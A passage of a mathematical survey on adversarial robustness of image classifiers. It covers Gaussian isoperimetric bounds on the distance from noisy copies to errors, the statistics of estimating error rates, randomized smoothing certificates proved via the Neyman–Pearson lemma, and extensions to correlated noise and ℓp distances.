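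The 99% limit is exactly twice the median limit, which follows from an argument by Mahloujifar and colleagues. The argument uses the Gaussian inequality only for sets that hold at least half of the probability. Enlarging such a set by 2.33σ, here 0.233, raises its probability to at least 99%. Suppose fewer than half of the copies were within 0.233 of E. The remaining region would hold more than half of the copies, so more than 99% of all copies would be within 0.233 of it. Since E is at least 0.233 away from that region, E would have a probability below 1%, which contradicts μ = 0.01. So at least half of the copies are within 0.233 of E, and enlarging that half by another 0.233 reaches 99%. The median bound therefore needs only this special case of the 1974–1975 theorem.

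An attacker who wants to cause a mistake starts from a copy that the classifier gets right. At low error rates, excluding the misclassified copies hardly changes the bound on the median distance. The bound rises from 0.233 to 0.234 for μ = 0.01, and from 0.128 to 0.141 for μ = 0.1.

#### The average distance

The average of a distance is the integral, over all r, of the probability that the distance exceeds r. Step 2 limits that probability to 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). With t = −Φ⁻¹(μ), integrating gives

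average of d(X, E) ≤ σ(t(1 − μ) + φ(t)),

where φ is again the standard normal density. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, this is 0.1 × (2.303 + 0.027) = 0.233, which agrees with the median limit to three decimal places. For μ = 0.5, the median distance is zero but the average can be as large as 0.040. Half of the copies are then errors with distance zero, and the others still have some way to go.

Talagrand's inequality quickly gives a cruder limit. The distribution of the noisy copies that land in E has relative entropy ln(1/μ) with respect to the distribution of all noisy copies. By the inequality, we can therefore move all the noisy copies into E with a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ)). Each copy moves at least its distance to E, so the average distance to E satisfies the same bound, which is 0.303 in the example.

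Dohmatob uses a longer derivation, through enlargements, and gets σ(√(2 ln(1/μ)) + √(π/2)), which is 0.429. He treats √(2 ln(1/μ)) as approximately equal to −Φ⁻¹(μ), but at an error rate of 1% the two are 3.03 and 2.33. However, his formula also covers distributions for which nobody knows the extremal sets.

### Error rates from 10% to 10⁻¹⁵

The permitted distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The distances in the table are for σ = 0.1 and scale in proportion to σ.

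| Noise error rate μ | −Φ⁻¹(μ) | Half of copies within | 99% of copies within | σ√(2 ln(1/μ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.128 | 0.361 | 0.215 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.233 | 0.465 | 0.303 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 0.309 | 0.542 | 0.372 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.72 | 0.372 | 0.605 | 0.429 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 0.426 | 0.659 | 0.480 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 0.475 | 0.708 | 0.526 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 0.600 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 0.703 | 0.936 | 0.743 |
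| 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.94 | 0.794 | 1.027 | 0.831 |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to one in a quadrillion increases the median limit by a factor of about six. At the lower rate, a change as large as the limit, spread evenly across a CIFAR-10 image, would still alter each colour value by fewer than four brightness steps.

The last column explains the slow growth. The normal distribution's tail satisfies Φ(−t) ≤ e^(−t²/2) for every t ≥ 0. If t = −Φ⁻¹(μ), the left side is μ, and taking logarithms gives

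−Φ⁻¹(μ) ≤ √(2 ln(1/μ)).

The formula depends on the error rate only through the square root of its logarithm. It is about 30% too high at an error rate of 1% and about 5% too high at 10⁻¹⁵. Franceschi and colleagues used the same simplification for linear classifiers, so their factor at a 1% error rate is 0.33 (1/3.03) instead of the exact 0.43 (1/2.33).

Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate also adds less to the median limit than the one before. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.076, while going from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁵ adds 0.029. Tripling the limit from 0.233, its value at a 1% error rate, requires an error rate of about 1 in 700 billion.

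The limit is proportional to σ when μ is fixed, but a given classifier usually makes more errors as σ increases, so adding noise may not raise the limit. Limits at different noise scales also apply to different clouds of points, so a limit at σ = 0.2 doesn't replace one at σ = 0.1.

### Working backwards from a distance

The bound also gives the error rate that a classifier must reach before a given robustness is possible. If the median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error is m, then −σΦ⁻¹(μ) ≥ m, so

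μ ≤ Φ(−m/σ).

Ford and colleagues apply the bound to ImageNet with σ = 0.6 and a distance of 5, below which their altered images looked almost identical to the originals. That distance is 8.33σ, so the median distance can reach 5 only if the error rate under noise is at most Φ(−8.33), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. They state the requirement as an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵, which is correct but somewhat lenient, because a rate of exactly 10⁻¹⁵ limits the median distance to 4.76.

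Their own networks were far from this. The one they trained on noise of scale 0.6 misclassified 40.3% of noisy test images at that scale and 26.7% of clean ones.

An error rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ is too small to confirm by sampling. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ noisy copies of one image without an error. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) needed 110 seconds to run 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image through a network. At that speed, the test would take more than two million years. Refuting such a claim is much easier. For example, if the error rate at σ = 0.6 is one in a million, the median distance to the nearest error is at most 2.85.

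For the same median distance, a smaller noise scale requires a lower error rate. A median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of at most 20% at σ = 0.6, but at most 3 in 10 million at σ = 0.1. A median distance of 5 at σ = 0.1 would require a rate of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵, which is effectively zero.

A low error rate under noise is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. An error set with a tiny probability can still be close to almost every noisy copy if it consists of many thin pieces, like the parallel slabs described earlier.

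### Average error rates

The theorem applies to one clean input at a time, using the error rate in noise around that input. Papers usually report accuracy in noise as an average over a whole test set, and putting that average into the bound generally gives a wrong result.

The bound applies to each image's error rate and can fail for an average over images. Suppose the noise has scale 0.1, and the classifier makes no errors anywhere around one image but errs on 2% of the noisy copies of another. The theorem puts at least 61% of the second image's copies within 0.233 of an error, which is 30% of all copies. Inserting the average error rate of 1% into the bound would wrongly put half of all copies within that distance. The guaranteed share stays below half at any distance, because the first image's copies have no errors near them or far away.

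Using the average error rate can make errors look closer than the theorem guarantees, even when every image has some errors. For a fixed r, the guaranteed share Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ) is a concave function of μ, so the average of the shares for several images is at most the share at their average rate. The median limit −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is convex for μ below one half, so the average of the limits is at least the limit at the average rate. For example, two images with error rates of 0.1% and 1.9% have limits of 0.309 and 0.207, which average 0.258, while the limit at their average rate of 1% is 0.233.

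The worst case is a classifier that is always wrong on 1% of the images and always right on the rest, whatever the noise. Its average error rate is 1%, and only the 1% of noisy copies made from the misclassified images are near an error.

Something like this probably happens at small noise scales. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of scale 0.00625, and it misclassified 4.0% of the noisy test images. Putting 4% into the bound would place half of all noisy copies within 0.011 of an error. But an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets about 5% of the clean test images wrong, so most of the 4% are presumably images the network would get wrong without any noise, and they give no information about how close the other 96% are to an error.

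The average also depends on which images are included. With noise of scale 0.15, the same kind of network misclassified 22.5% of noisy copies of test images and 0.1% of those of training images.

#### Error rates image by image

The remedy is to measure the error rate separately around each image. Ford and colleagues did this for the CIFAR-10 test set, using networks trained on noise. For the network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. They concluded that the errors under noise were not due to a few unusual images.

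For each image in that 40%, the median distance from its noisy copies to an error is at most 0.309. The other 60% have error rates below one in a thousand, so that figure gives no limit for them. Across the whole test set, at least 20% of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.309 of an error, and at least about 40% are within 0.542.

The average error rate still supports a weaker claim. In the ImageNet example at σ = 0.6, an image can have a median distance of at least 5 only if the error rate around it is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The average rate was 40.3%. If more than 59.7% of the images had rates that close to zero, the average would be below 40.3% even if the network misclassified every noisy copy of every other image. The median distance is therefore less than 5 for at least 40% of the images.

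### Error rates from a sample

The error rate around a single image is also estimated from a finite number of random draws. Suppose a classifier errs on 10 of 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The measured rate is 1%, which gives a median limit of 0.233. If the true rate is lower, the true limit is larger, and the claim of 0.233 may be false. A safe claim needs a lower confidence limit on the rate, a number that the true rate exceeds with high probability.

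The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which here is the error rate at which 10 or more errors in 1,000 draws would occur only 5% of the time. That rate is 0.54%, and Φ⁻¹(0.0054) is about −2.55, so the median distance is at most 0.255 with 95% confidence.

The true error rate could be little more than half the measured one, but the limit on the distance would then be only about 9% higher. The limit grows slowly as the error rate falls, which makes robustness hard to improve but also means that errors in measuring the rate have little effect on it.

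| Errors | Draws | Measured rate | Lower limit on rate (95%) | Median limit from measured rate | Median limit from lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.309 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.54% | 0.233 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8.5% | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.84% | 0.233 | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.95% | 0.233 | 0.235 |

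If 1,000 draws produce no errors, the true error rate could be anything from zero to about 0.3%, so the theorem gives no limit on the distance to the nearest error. It does give a limit if even one draw produces an error.

A common shortcut subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the measured rate. For 10 errors it gives 0.48%, close to the exact answer, but for a single error it gives a useless negative rate. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) notes that the Clopper–Pearson limit is exact but has no closed formula, so software must compute it numerically. The limit remains in common use, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists it alongside methods based on concentration inequalities.

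Cohen and colleagues face the same statistical problem in a different setting. They certify a new classifier that returns the original classifier's most common answer over noisy copies of the input, so they need a lower limit on how often the original gives that answer. Two features of their procedure are worth copying.

They allow a failure probability of only 0.1% per image. At 5%, up to about 500 of the 10,000 limits computed for the CIFAR-10 test set could be wrong, compared with up to about 10 at 0.1%. The stricter setting loosens the limits only slightly. For 10 errors in 1,000 draws, the lower limit on the error rate falls to 0.30% and the median limit rises to 0.275.

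They also take 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate how common it is. Fresh draws are also needed when an experimenter adjusts σ until the measured error rate is 1%. The error rate on the draws used for the adjustment is biased towards 1%, so the rate used in the bound should come from new draws.

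## 2019: what can be said about the clean input

The isoperimetric bound limits the distance to the nearest error for at least half of the noisy copies. It does not cover the clean input x0, which is a single point and so has Gaussian measure zero. The clean input can be much further from an error than the noisy copies are, or much closer.

### Errors far away and errors close by

In the opening section's example, with n = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the classifier is right within 5.71 of x0 and wrong beyond. That radius comes from the Gaussian measure of a ball, which has no closed formula, as *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes. For a ball centred on x0, however, statistical software can compute the measure using the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of n squared standard normal numbers.

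For n = 3,072, the median of that distribution is 3,071 and the 99th percentile is 3,257. Taking square roots and multiplying by σ gives 5.54 for the length of the median noise vector and 5.71 for the radius of the ball. The median noisy copy is therefore 0.165 from an error, while the clean input is 5.71 away, more than 24 times the limit of 0.233.

The error rate alone limits d(x0, E), the distance from the clean input to the error set, to 5.71 when μ = 1%. If x0 is at distance d from E, then E lies entirely outside the ball of radius d around x0, so μ is at most the probability that a noisy copy of x0 lands outside that ball. The limit hardly changes with the error rate, from 5.63 at μ = 10% to 5.88 at one in a million. It adds little to the observation that a misclassified noisy copy is itself an error, about 5.5 from x0.

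The opposite case is the small ball of errors from the opening section, with radius 0.01 and centre 0.05 from x0. Its Gaussian measure is about 10⁻⁷⁷⁶⁴, so we would never find it by sampling random noise.

This can happen even when the region is large. If the region is a ball of radius 10, nearly twice the length of the noise vector, and x0 lies 0.04 outside its surface, fewer than one in 10⁵⁵ noisy copies land in it. The noise moves a copy about 5.5 sideways, and over that distance the ball's surface curves away from its tangent plane by about 1.7. To enter the ball, a typical copy would also have to move about 1.7 towards it, which is 17 standard deviations. If the boundary were flat and at the same distance, 34% of the copies would cross it.

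So a classifier can pass a test on a million noisy copies of a photograph and still fail on a nearly identical photograph. To conclude anything about the clean input, we need more information about the shape of E or a different classifier.

### Attacks on trained networks

Ford and colleagues looked for that further information in trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, and compared it with the distance from the clean image to the nearest error they could find. For a flat boundary, the distance is 2.33 times the noise scale. They searched for errors with projected gradient descent (PGD), only up to a distance of 1.

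The experiments covered ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. In plots of medians over groups of 50 images, most points were close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further from the clean images than the line predicts.

Two images show how rough the agreement between the half-space formula and PGD can be. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.04, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. The paper gives the error rate under noise as 0.21%, which would predict 0.115, whereas a rate of 2.1% reproduces the 0.081. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda at σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.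 When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error.

MNIST was an exception. A network trained on adversarial examples resisted small changes to the pixels, but it correctly classified only 78.2% of images with noise of scale 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat, since the network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white.

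*How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) explains that an attack gives only an upper estimate of the distance, because a closer error may exist. The 0.159 could therefore be due to either a curved boundary or an incomplete search. The panda's 0.189 is stronger evidence of a departure from the formula, because a better search could only reduce that distance.

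The same group also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the medians were close to the isoperimetric limit, so in this respect the error sets were much like half-spaces.

### Boundaries in other directions

Agreement in the direction of an attack doesn't imply that the whole boundary is flat. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews two-dimensional slices through the input space around an image, and reports that the same network's boundary can be strongly curved in one slice and nearly flat in another. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is usually far from the image. The same would be true of a half-space, because a random direction runs almost parallel to its boundary.

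*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in many directions within subspaces around test images. The distance varied less for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one. From the centre of a ball, the boundary is equally far in every direction, while for a half-space the distance is infinite in half of all directions. The adversarially trained network's region was therefore somewhat closer in shape to a ball, which fits the deviation that Ford and colleagues saw. The measurement left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values, so it probably understates the variation.

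### A majority vote over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues obtained a guarantee at the clean input without any assumption about the boundary, by changing the classifier. From a base classifier f they build a smoothed classifier g. To label a point x, g takes the noisy copies of x, labels each of them with f, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c for which P[f(x + ε) = c] is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

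Suppose f errs on a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies of x0. Then g is right at x0, because the correct label has more than half of the votes. The theorem extends this to nearby points:

g(x0 + δ) is correct for every δ with |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ).

Because the Gaussian is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) equals −Φ⁻¹(μ), so the radius equals the one in the isoperimetric bound. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, it is 0.233. At least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.233 of an error of the base classifier f, while the smoothed classifier g makes no errors within 0.233 of the clean input.

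Two earlier papers proved guarantees of this kind for smoothed classifiers, but with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the error rate μ alone.

### The proof with the Neyman–Pearson lemma

When an attacker moves the clean input by δ, its noisy copies also shift by δ. Let X ~ N(x0, σ²I) be a noisy copy of the clean input and Y ~ N(x0 + δ, σ²I) a noisy copy of the shifted one. We know P[X ∈ E] = μ, and g is right at x0 + δ if P[Y ∈ E] is below one half. We need to find how large P[Y ∈ E] can be over all sets E with P[X ∈ E] = μ.

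Neyman and Pearson solved an equivalent problem in 1933. A statistician has a data point from one of two known distributions and must decide which one it came from. For a given rate of false alarms, Neyman and Pearson showed that the statistician detects the second distribution most often by choosing it at the points where its density is highest relative to the first's. Here the false-alarm rate is μ, and the detection rate is P[Y ∈ E].

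1. Compute the ratio. The densities of Y and X at a point z have the ratio

exp( δ·(z − x0)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through the inner product δ·(z − x0) and increases with it. The points where the ratio exceeds some value τ therefore form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

2. Choose the half-space. Let u = δ/|δ| and t = −Φ⁻¹(μ), and let H be the set of points with u·(z − x0) ≥ σt. Along u, X − x0 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so P[X ∈ H] = Φ(−t) = μ. Let τ be the ratio on the boundary of H. The ratio is at least τ inside H and below τ outside.

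3. Compare E with H. Both have probability μ under X, so the part of E outside H and the part of H outside E also have equal probability under X. Write these parts as E∖H and H∖E. Then

P[Y ∈ E∖H] ≤ τ P[X ∈ E∖H] = τ P[X ∈ H∖E] ≤ P[Y ∈ H∖E].

Adding P[Y ∈ E ∩ H] to both ends gives P[Y ∈ E] ≤ P[Y ∈ H].

4. Evaluate the half-space. Along u, Y − x0 is normal with mean |δ| and standard deviation σ, so

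P[Y ∈ E] ≤ P[Y ∈ H] = Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + |δ|/σ).

The right-hand side is below one half exactly when |δ| < −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which proves the theorem.

In the running example, a shift of 0.1 gives τ = e^(2.326 − 0.5) ≈ 6.2. Points just inside H become about six times as likely, and the factor is larger for points further in. An error rate of 1% can rise to at most 9.2% after a shift of 0.1 and 37% after a shift of 0.2, and it can't reach 50% until the shift is 0.233.

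The same calculation shows why the radius can't be improved. If the error set is H and the shift is longer than 0.233, the vote goes to the wrong label. Cohen and colleagues conclude that when only the label probabilities are known, the perturbations against which the vote is provably safe form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example for the base classifier f at distance 0.1 from x0. Although f misclassifies this point, step 4 implies that it classifies at least 90.8% of the point's noisy copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the adversarial perturbation.

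### One push for every copy, or a separate push for each

Half-spaces are the best error sets in the isoperimetric theorem because they keep the noisy copies as far from an error as possible, but they are the worst in the smoothing theorem because the majority vote becomes wrong after the shortest shift. The expression Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ) appears in both proofs, as a lower limit in the first and an upper limit in the second.

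The two theorems allow different movements. In the isoperimetric theorem each noisy copy moves separately, by up to r, towards whichever error is nearest to it. In the smoothing theorem the attacker chooses one shift δ, and all the copies move together. A common shift can never bring more copies into E than separate movements of the same length, because if X + δ is in E, then X is within |δ| of E. The half-space value lies between the two:

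P[X + δ ∈ E] ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + |δ|/σ) ≤ P[d(X, E) ≤ |δ|].

The first inequality comes from the Neyman–Pearson argument, and the second is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *On Harnack inequalities and optimal transportation* (2012) combined the same two steps in a more general setting, the spread of heat on curved spaces.

For a half-space, the nearest error lies in the same direction from every copy, so a common shift in that direction does as well as separate movements and all three quantities are equal. For any other shape, the nearest errors lie in different directions from different copies. More copies then reach an error by moving separately than they would with a half-space, and fewer reach one by moving together. The table gives the two outer quantities for three error sets from earlier sections, with n = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%. The middle quantity is 37% for all three sets.

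| Error set | Copies in error after the worst common shift of 0.2 | Copies with an error within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 37% | 37% |
| Two opposite half-spaces | 28% | 56% |
| Everything beyond 5.71 from x0 | 1.1% | 69% |

If the error set is two opposite half-spaces, a shift towards one is a shift away from the other, so only half of the error set contributes. If the error set is the outside of a ball around the clean input, almost every noisy copy is close to the error set, but each has to move outwards in its own direction to reach it. A common shift is nearly perpendicular to almost all of those directions.

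The comparison can also be stated in terms of thresholds. Let μ(x) be the error rate of f among the noisy copies of a point x. When x moves by a distance r, the threshold Φ⁻¹(μ(x)) changes by at most r/σ. When E is enlarged by r instead, the threshold of its measure rises by at least r/σ, as in the section on the isoperimetric inequality. Both bounds are attained when E is a half-space.

### The linear classifier

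The two theorems agree for a linear two-class classifier. If the clean input is on the correct side of the flat boundary, at distance b, then −σΦ⁻¹(μ) equals b, and the median noisy copy is also b from the nearest error, as earlier sections showed.

The smoothing theorem applies to g, which here is the same classifier as f. The noise is symmetric around any point x, so more than half of the noisy copies of x lie on the same side of the boundary as x, and the vote returns f(x). The theorem guarantees that g is right within distance b of the clean input, and since g is f, the nearest error is at distance exactly b.

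This agreement doesn't depend on σ, because more noise raises the error rate and the larger σ in the formula offsets the increase exactly. For a curved boundary, the offset may not be exact, so the certified radius can change with σ.

### The two error sets under smoothing

Smoothing gives very different results for the two error sets at the start of this section. The table compares each base classifier f with its smoothed version g, again with n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1. The distances for g come from the theorem and from a direct calculation.

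| Errors of f | f: clean input to nearest error | f: median noisy copy to nearest error | g: guaranteed distance | g: actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space, μ = 1% | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Everything beyond 5.71 from x0, μ = 1% | 5.71 | 0.165 | 0.233 | 1.36 |
| Ball of radius 0.01 centred 0.05 from x0 | 0.04 | 5.53 | 18.9 | no errors |

Smoothing removes the small ball of errors, because too few noisy copies of any input land in it to change the vote. The smoothed classifier has no errors, even though the original had one right next to the clean input.

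For the outside of the ball, smoothing makes the classifier less robust. A shift of length |δ| is almost perpendicular to the noise, so the squared distance of a typical noisy copy from x0 becomes about 5.54² + |δ|². The vote changes when this reaches 5.71², at |δ| = 1.36, whereas the base classifier was safe up to 5.71. The guarantee of 0.233 is correct but almost six times smaller than 1.36, because it must also hold for the half-space.

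Once σ exceeds about 0.103, more than half of the noisy copies fall outside the ball, and g is wrong at the clean input itself. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) examines this effect for decision regions that are bounded or shaped like a cone. For a point on the axis of a cone, the certified radius grows with σ and then falls to zero. In the paper's experiments, the average certified radius stopped growing at a noise scale between 0.5 and 1.

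### More than two labels

The two-class theorem still holds when there are many labels, since a label with more than half of the votes always wins. It is wasteful, though, when the wrong votes are divided among several labels. Cohen and colleagues prove a sharper version. If the most common label has probability p_A among the noisy copies and the runner-up has p_B, then g keeps its answer for all shifts shorter than

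(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson argument twice. After a shift of length |δ|, the leading label has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), and the runner-up has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |δ|/σ). The first bound exceeds the second as long as |δ| is below the radius.

With p_A = 0.7, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, this radius is 0.090, compared with 0.052 from the two-class version. A label with less than half of the votes can also have a certified radius. For example, the radius is 0.051 with p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1.

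In two-class problems, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Cohen and colleagues use this simpler form in all their experiments, replacing p_B with 1 − p_A, because it requires estimating only one probability.

### Certifying real networks

Nobody can compute the vote of a neural network exactly, so the smoothing guarantee relies on a sample, using the procedure in the previous section. It needs an upper bound on the true error rate, whereas the isoperimetric bound needs a lower bound.

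The previous section's example had 10 errors in 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The lower 95% confidence limit on the error rate put the median copy within 0.255 of an error of f. The upper limit at the same confidence is 1.7%, so the smoothed classifier g has no error within 0.212 of the clean input. If f makes no errors in 1,000 copies, the isoperimetric bound gives no limit on the distance to an error, but the smoothing guarantee reaches its largest radius for that sample size, 0.275.

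The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if f is right everywhere, 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence certify a radius of only 3.8σ. Larger radii need either many more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained the base networks on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean photographs cannot be expected to classify noisy ones correctly. Their best results on ImageNet were as follows.

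| Certified radius | Images certified correct at that radius | Images classified correctly without an attack | Noise scale σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

A perturbation of length 1 could change 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps each. At a radius of 3, the vote was provably right on about one image in eight. Ford and colleagues' altered images looked almost unchanged even at a distance of 5.

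Certifying an image takes far more copies than classifying it. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the vote was right on 65% of ImageNet images. The procedure abstains when the leading label isn't clearly ahead, which it did on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The theorem doesn't cover abstentions. An attacker can cause one by moving an image to where the two leading labels have nearly equal shares, even at a distance slightly below the certified radius.

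### Using more than the error rate

The guarantee is the best possible if we know only μ about the base classifier. We can run any classifier on as many noisy copies of the input as we like, so we can measure more than μ.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, use the network's confidence scores, which ordinary voting discards. They consider a network that gives the leading label a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. If we know only that the average score is 0.55, the worst case is a network with score 1 on a half-space of probability 0.55 and score 0 elsewhere. With noise of σ = 0.1, its average score falls to one half after a shift of 0.013. If we know that every score is 0.55, the score is the same almost everywhere, so no shift can change the average. For real networks, they estimate the whole distribution of scores and apply the Neyman–Pearson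 lemma at several score levels. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this gave substantially larger certified radii than using the average alone.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also measure the error rate under a second noise distribution, for example one that cuts off the noise beyond a certain length. This second measurement distinguishes a classifier whose errors fill a half-space from one whose errors lie outside a ball. Both have an error rate of 1% under the original noise, but discarding the 1% of copies furthest from x0 removes all of the ball classifier's errors and few of the half-space classifier's.

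They prove that this information can increase the radius considerably. Suppose f makes no errors on a fixed share of the noisy copies, those with the shortest noise vectors. Then, for a related kind of noise with more of its probability near the centre, the certified radius is at least 0.02σ√n once n is large enough. This is larger than 2.33σ, the radius for a 1% error rate, only when n is above about 13,500, so the theorem doesn't help with CIFAR-10 images. It would give 7.8σ for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet. Li and colleagues report that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy the condition for a significant share of images, which would make its error set around those images look more like the outside of a ball than like a half-space.

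## 2021–2026: unequal noise, other distances and other distributions

The Gaussian isoperimetric bound was derived for noise of the same scale σ in every coordinate and for ℓ2 distance, but forms of it hold without either condition. If the noise is unequal or correlated, a different standard deviation replaces σ. For some other distances, the limit on the distance to an error grows with the dimension n.

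### Unequal and correlated noise

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates. Along a direction w of length 1, the noise is normal with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Let s be the largest value of this standard deviation over all directions. It is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and the noise reaches it along the corresponding eigenvector v. The bound becomes

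median of d(X, E) ≤ −sΦ⁻¹(μ).

1. Write a noisy copy as X = x0 + Σ^(1/2)Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian point and Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ.

2. This map stretches distances by at most s, because |Σ^(1/2)u|² = uᵀΣu ≤ s²|u|² for every vector u.

3. The median bound for Lipschitz maps from the section on 2016–2018 then applies, with s as the stretching factor.

For a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to w, the median distance is exactly −√(wᵀΣw)Φ⁻¹(μ). This equals the bound when w points along v, the direction of greatest noise, and is generally smaller for other half-spaces.

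Suppose the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has standard deviation 0.1 in all 3,072 coordinates. If the standard deviation in one coordinate increases to 0.5, the limit on the median distance at an error rate of 1% rises from 0.23 to 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16, although the typical length of the noise only rises from 5.54 to 5.56.

| Direction the half-space faces | Noise in that direction | Median distance at μ = 1% |
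|---|---|---|
| The noisier coordinate | 0.5 | 1.163 |
| Halfway between that coordinate and another | 0.361 | 0.839 |
| Equal weights on all 3,072 coordinates | 0.1004 | 0.234 |
| Any other single coordinate | 0.1 | 0.233 |

Few half-spaces come near the limit. Franceschi and colleagues note that wᵀΣw is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of Σ, and that for a typical direction w each weight is about 1/n. One large eigenvalue among thousands therefore hardly affects the average. If the classifier ignores the noisier coordinate, the old limit of 0.233 still holds, because the theorem applies to the remaining coordinates alone.

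Correlation can raise the limit even when the noise in each coordinate barely changes. Suppose the noise is independent with scale 0.1, and one shared random number with standard deviation 0.01 is added to all 3,072 coordinates, a change in overall brightness of about 2.5 steps out of 255. Each coordinate's standard deviation rises only from 0.1 to 0.1005. But the shared number moves the whole image along one direction with standard deviation 0.01√3,072, so s = √(0.1² + 3,072 × 0.01²) = 0.563 and the limit is 1.31. A classifier reaches this limit if it fails whenever the average brightness rises by more than 0.024.

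The smoothing guarantee for the clean input depends on the smallest standard deviation instead. Multiplying all differences by Σ^(−1/2) turns the noise into standard Gaussian noise, so the majority vote stays correct under every shift δ with |Σ^(−1/2)δ| < −Φ⁻¹(μ). The shortest shift outside this region points in the direction of least noise, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is still 0.233 in both examples, while the isoperimetric limits are 1.16 and 1.31. The radius and the limit are equal only when the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction.

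### Other ways of measuring distance

The ℓp length of a vector x is (Σ|x_i|^p)^(1/p), where Σ here means a sum over the coordinates. Setting p = 2 gives the usual length, p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. Much of the work on adversarial examples uses ℓ∞, often with a limit of 8 brightness steps per colour value.

For p ≥ 2, the same numerical bound holds in ℓp as in ℓ2. If a vector has ℓ2 length 1, every coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value, so |x_i|^p ≤ x_i² and its ℓp length is at most 1. By scaling, no vector's ℓp length exceeds its ℓ2 length, so every point within ℓ2 distance r of an error is also within ℓp distance r of it.

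The bound is also the best possible for these distances. If the boundary of a half-space is perpendicular to a coordinate axis, the shortest way to reach it is to change that one coordinate, and the length of this change is the same for every p.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved this and combined it with an arbitrary covariance matrix. For a Gaussian with covariance Σ and p ≥ 2, the probability of the ℓp enlargement of E by r is at least

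Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p),

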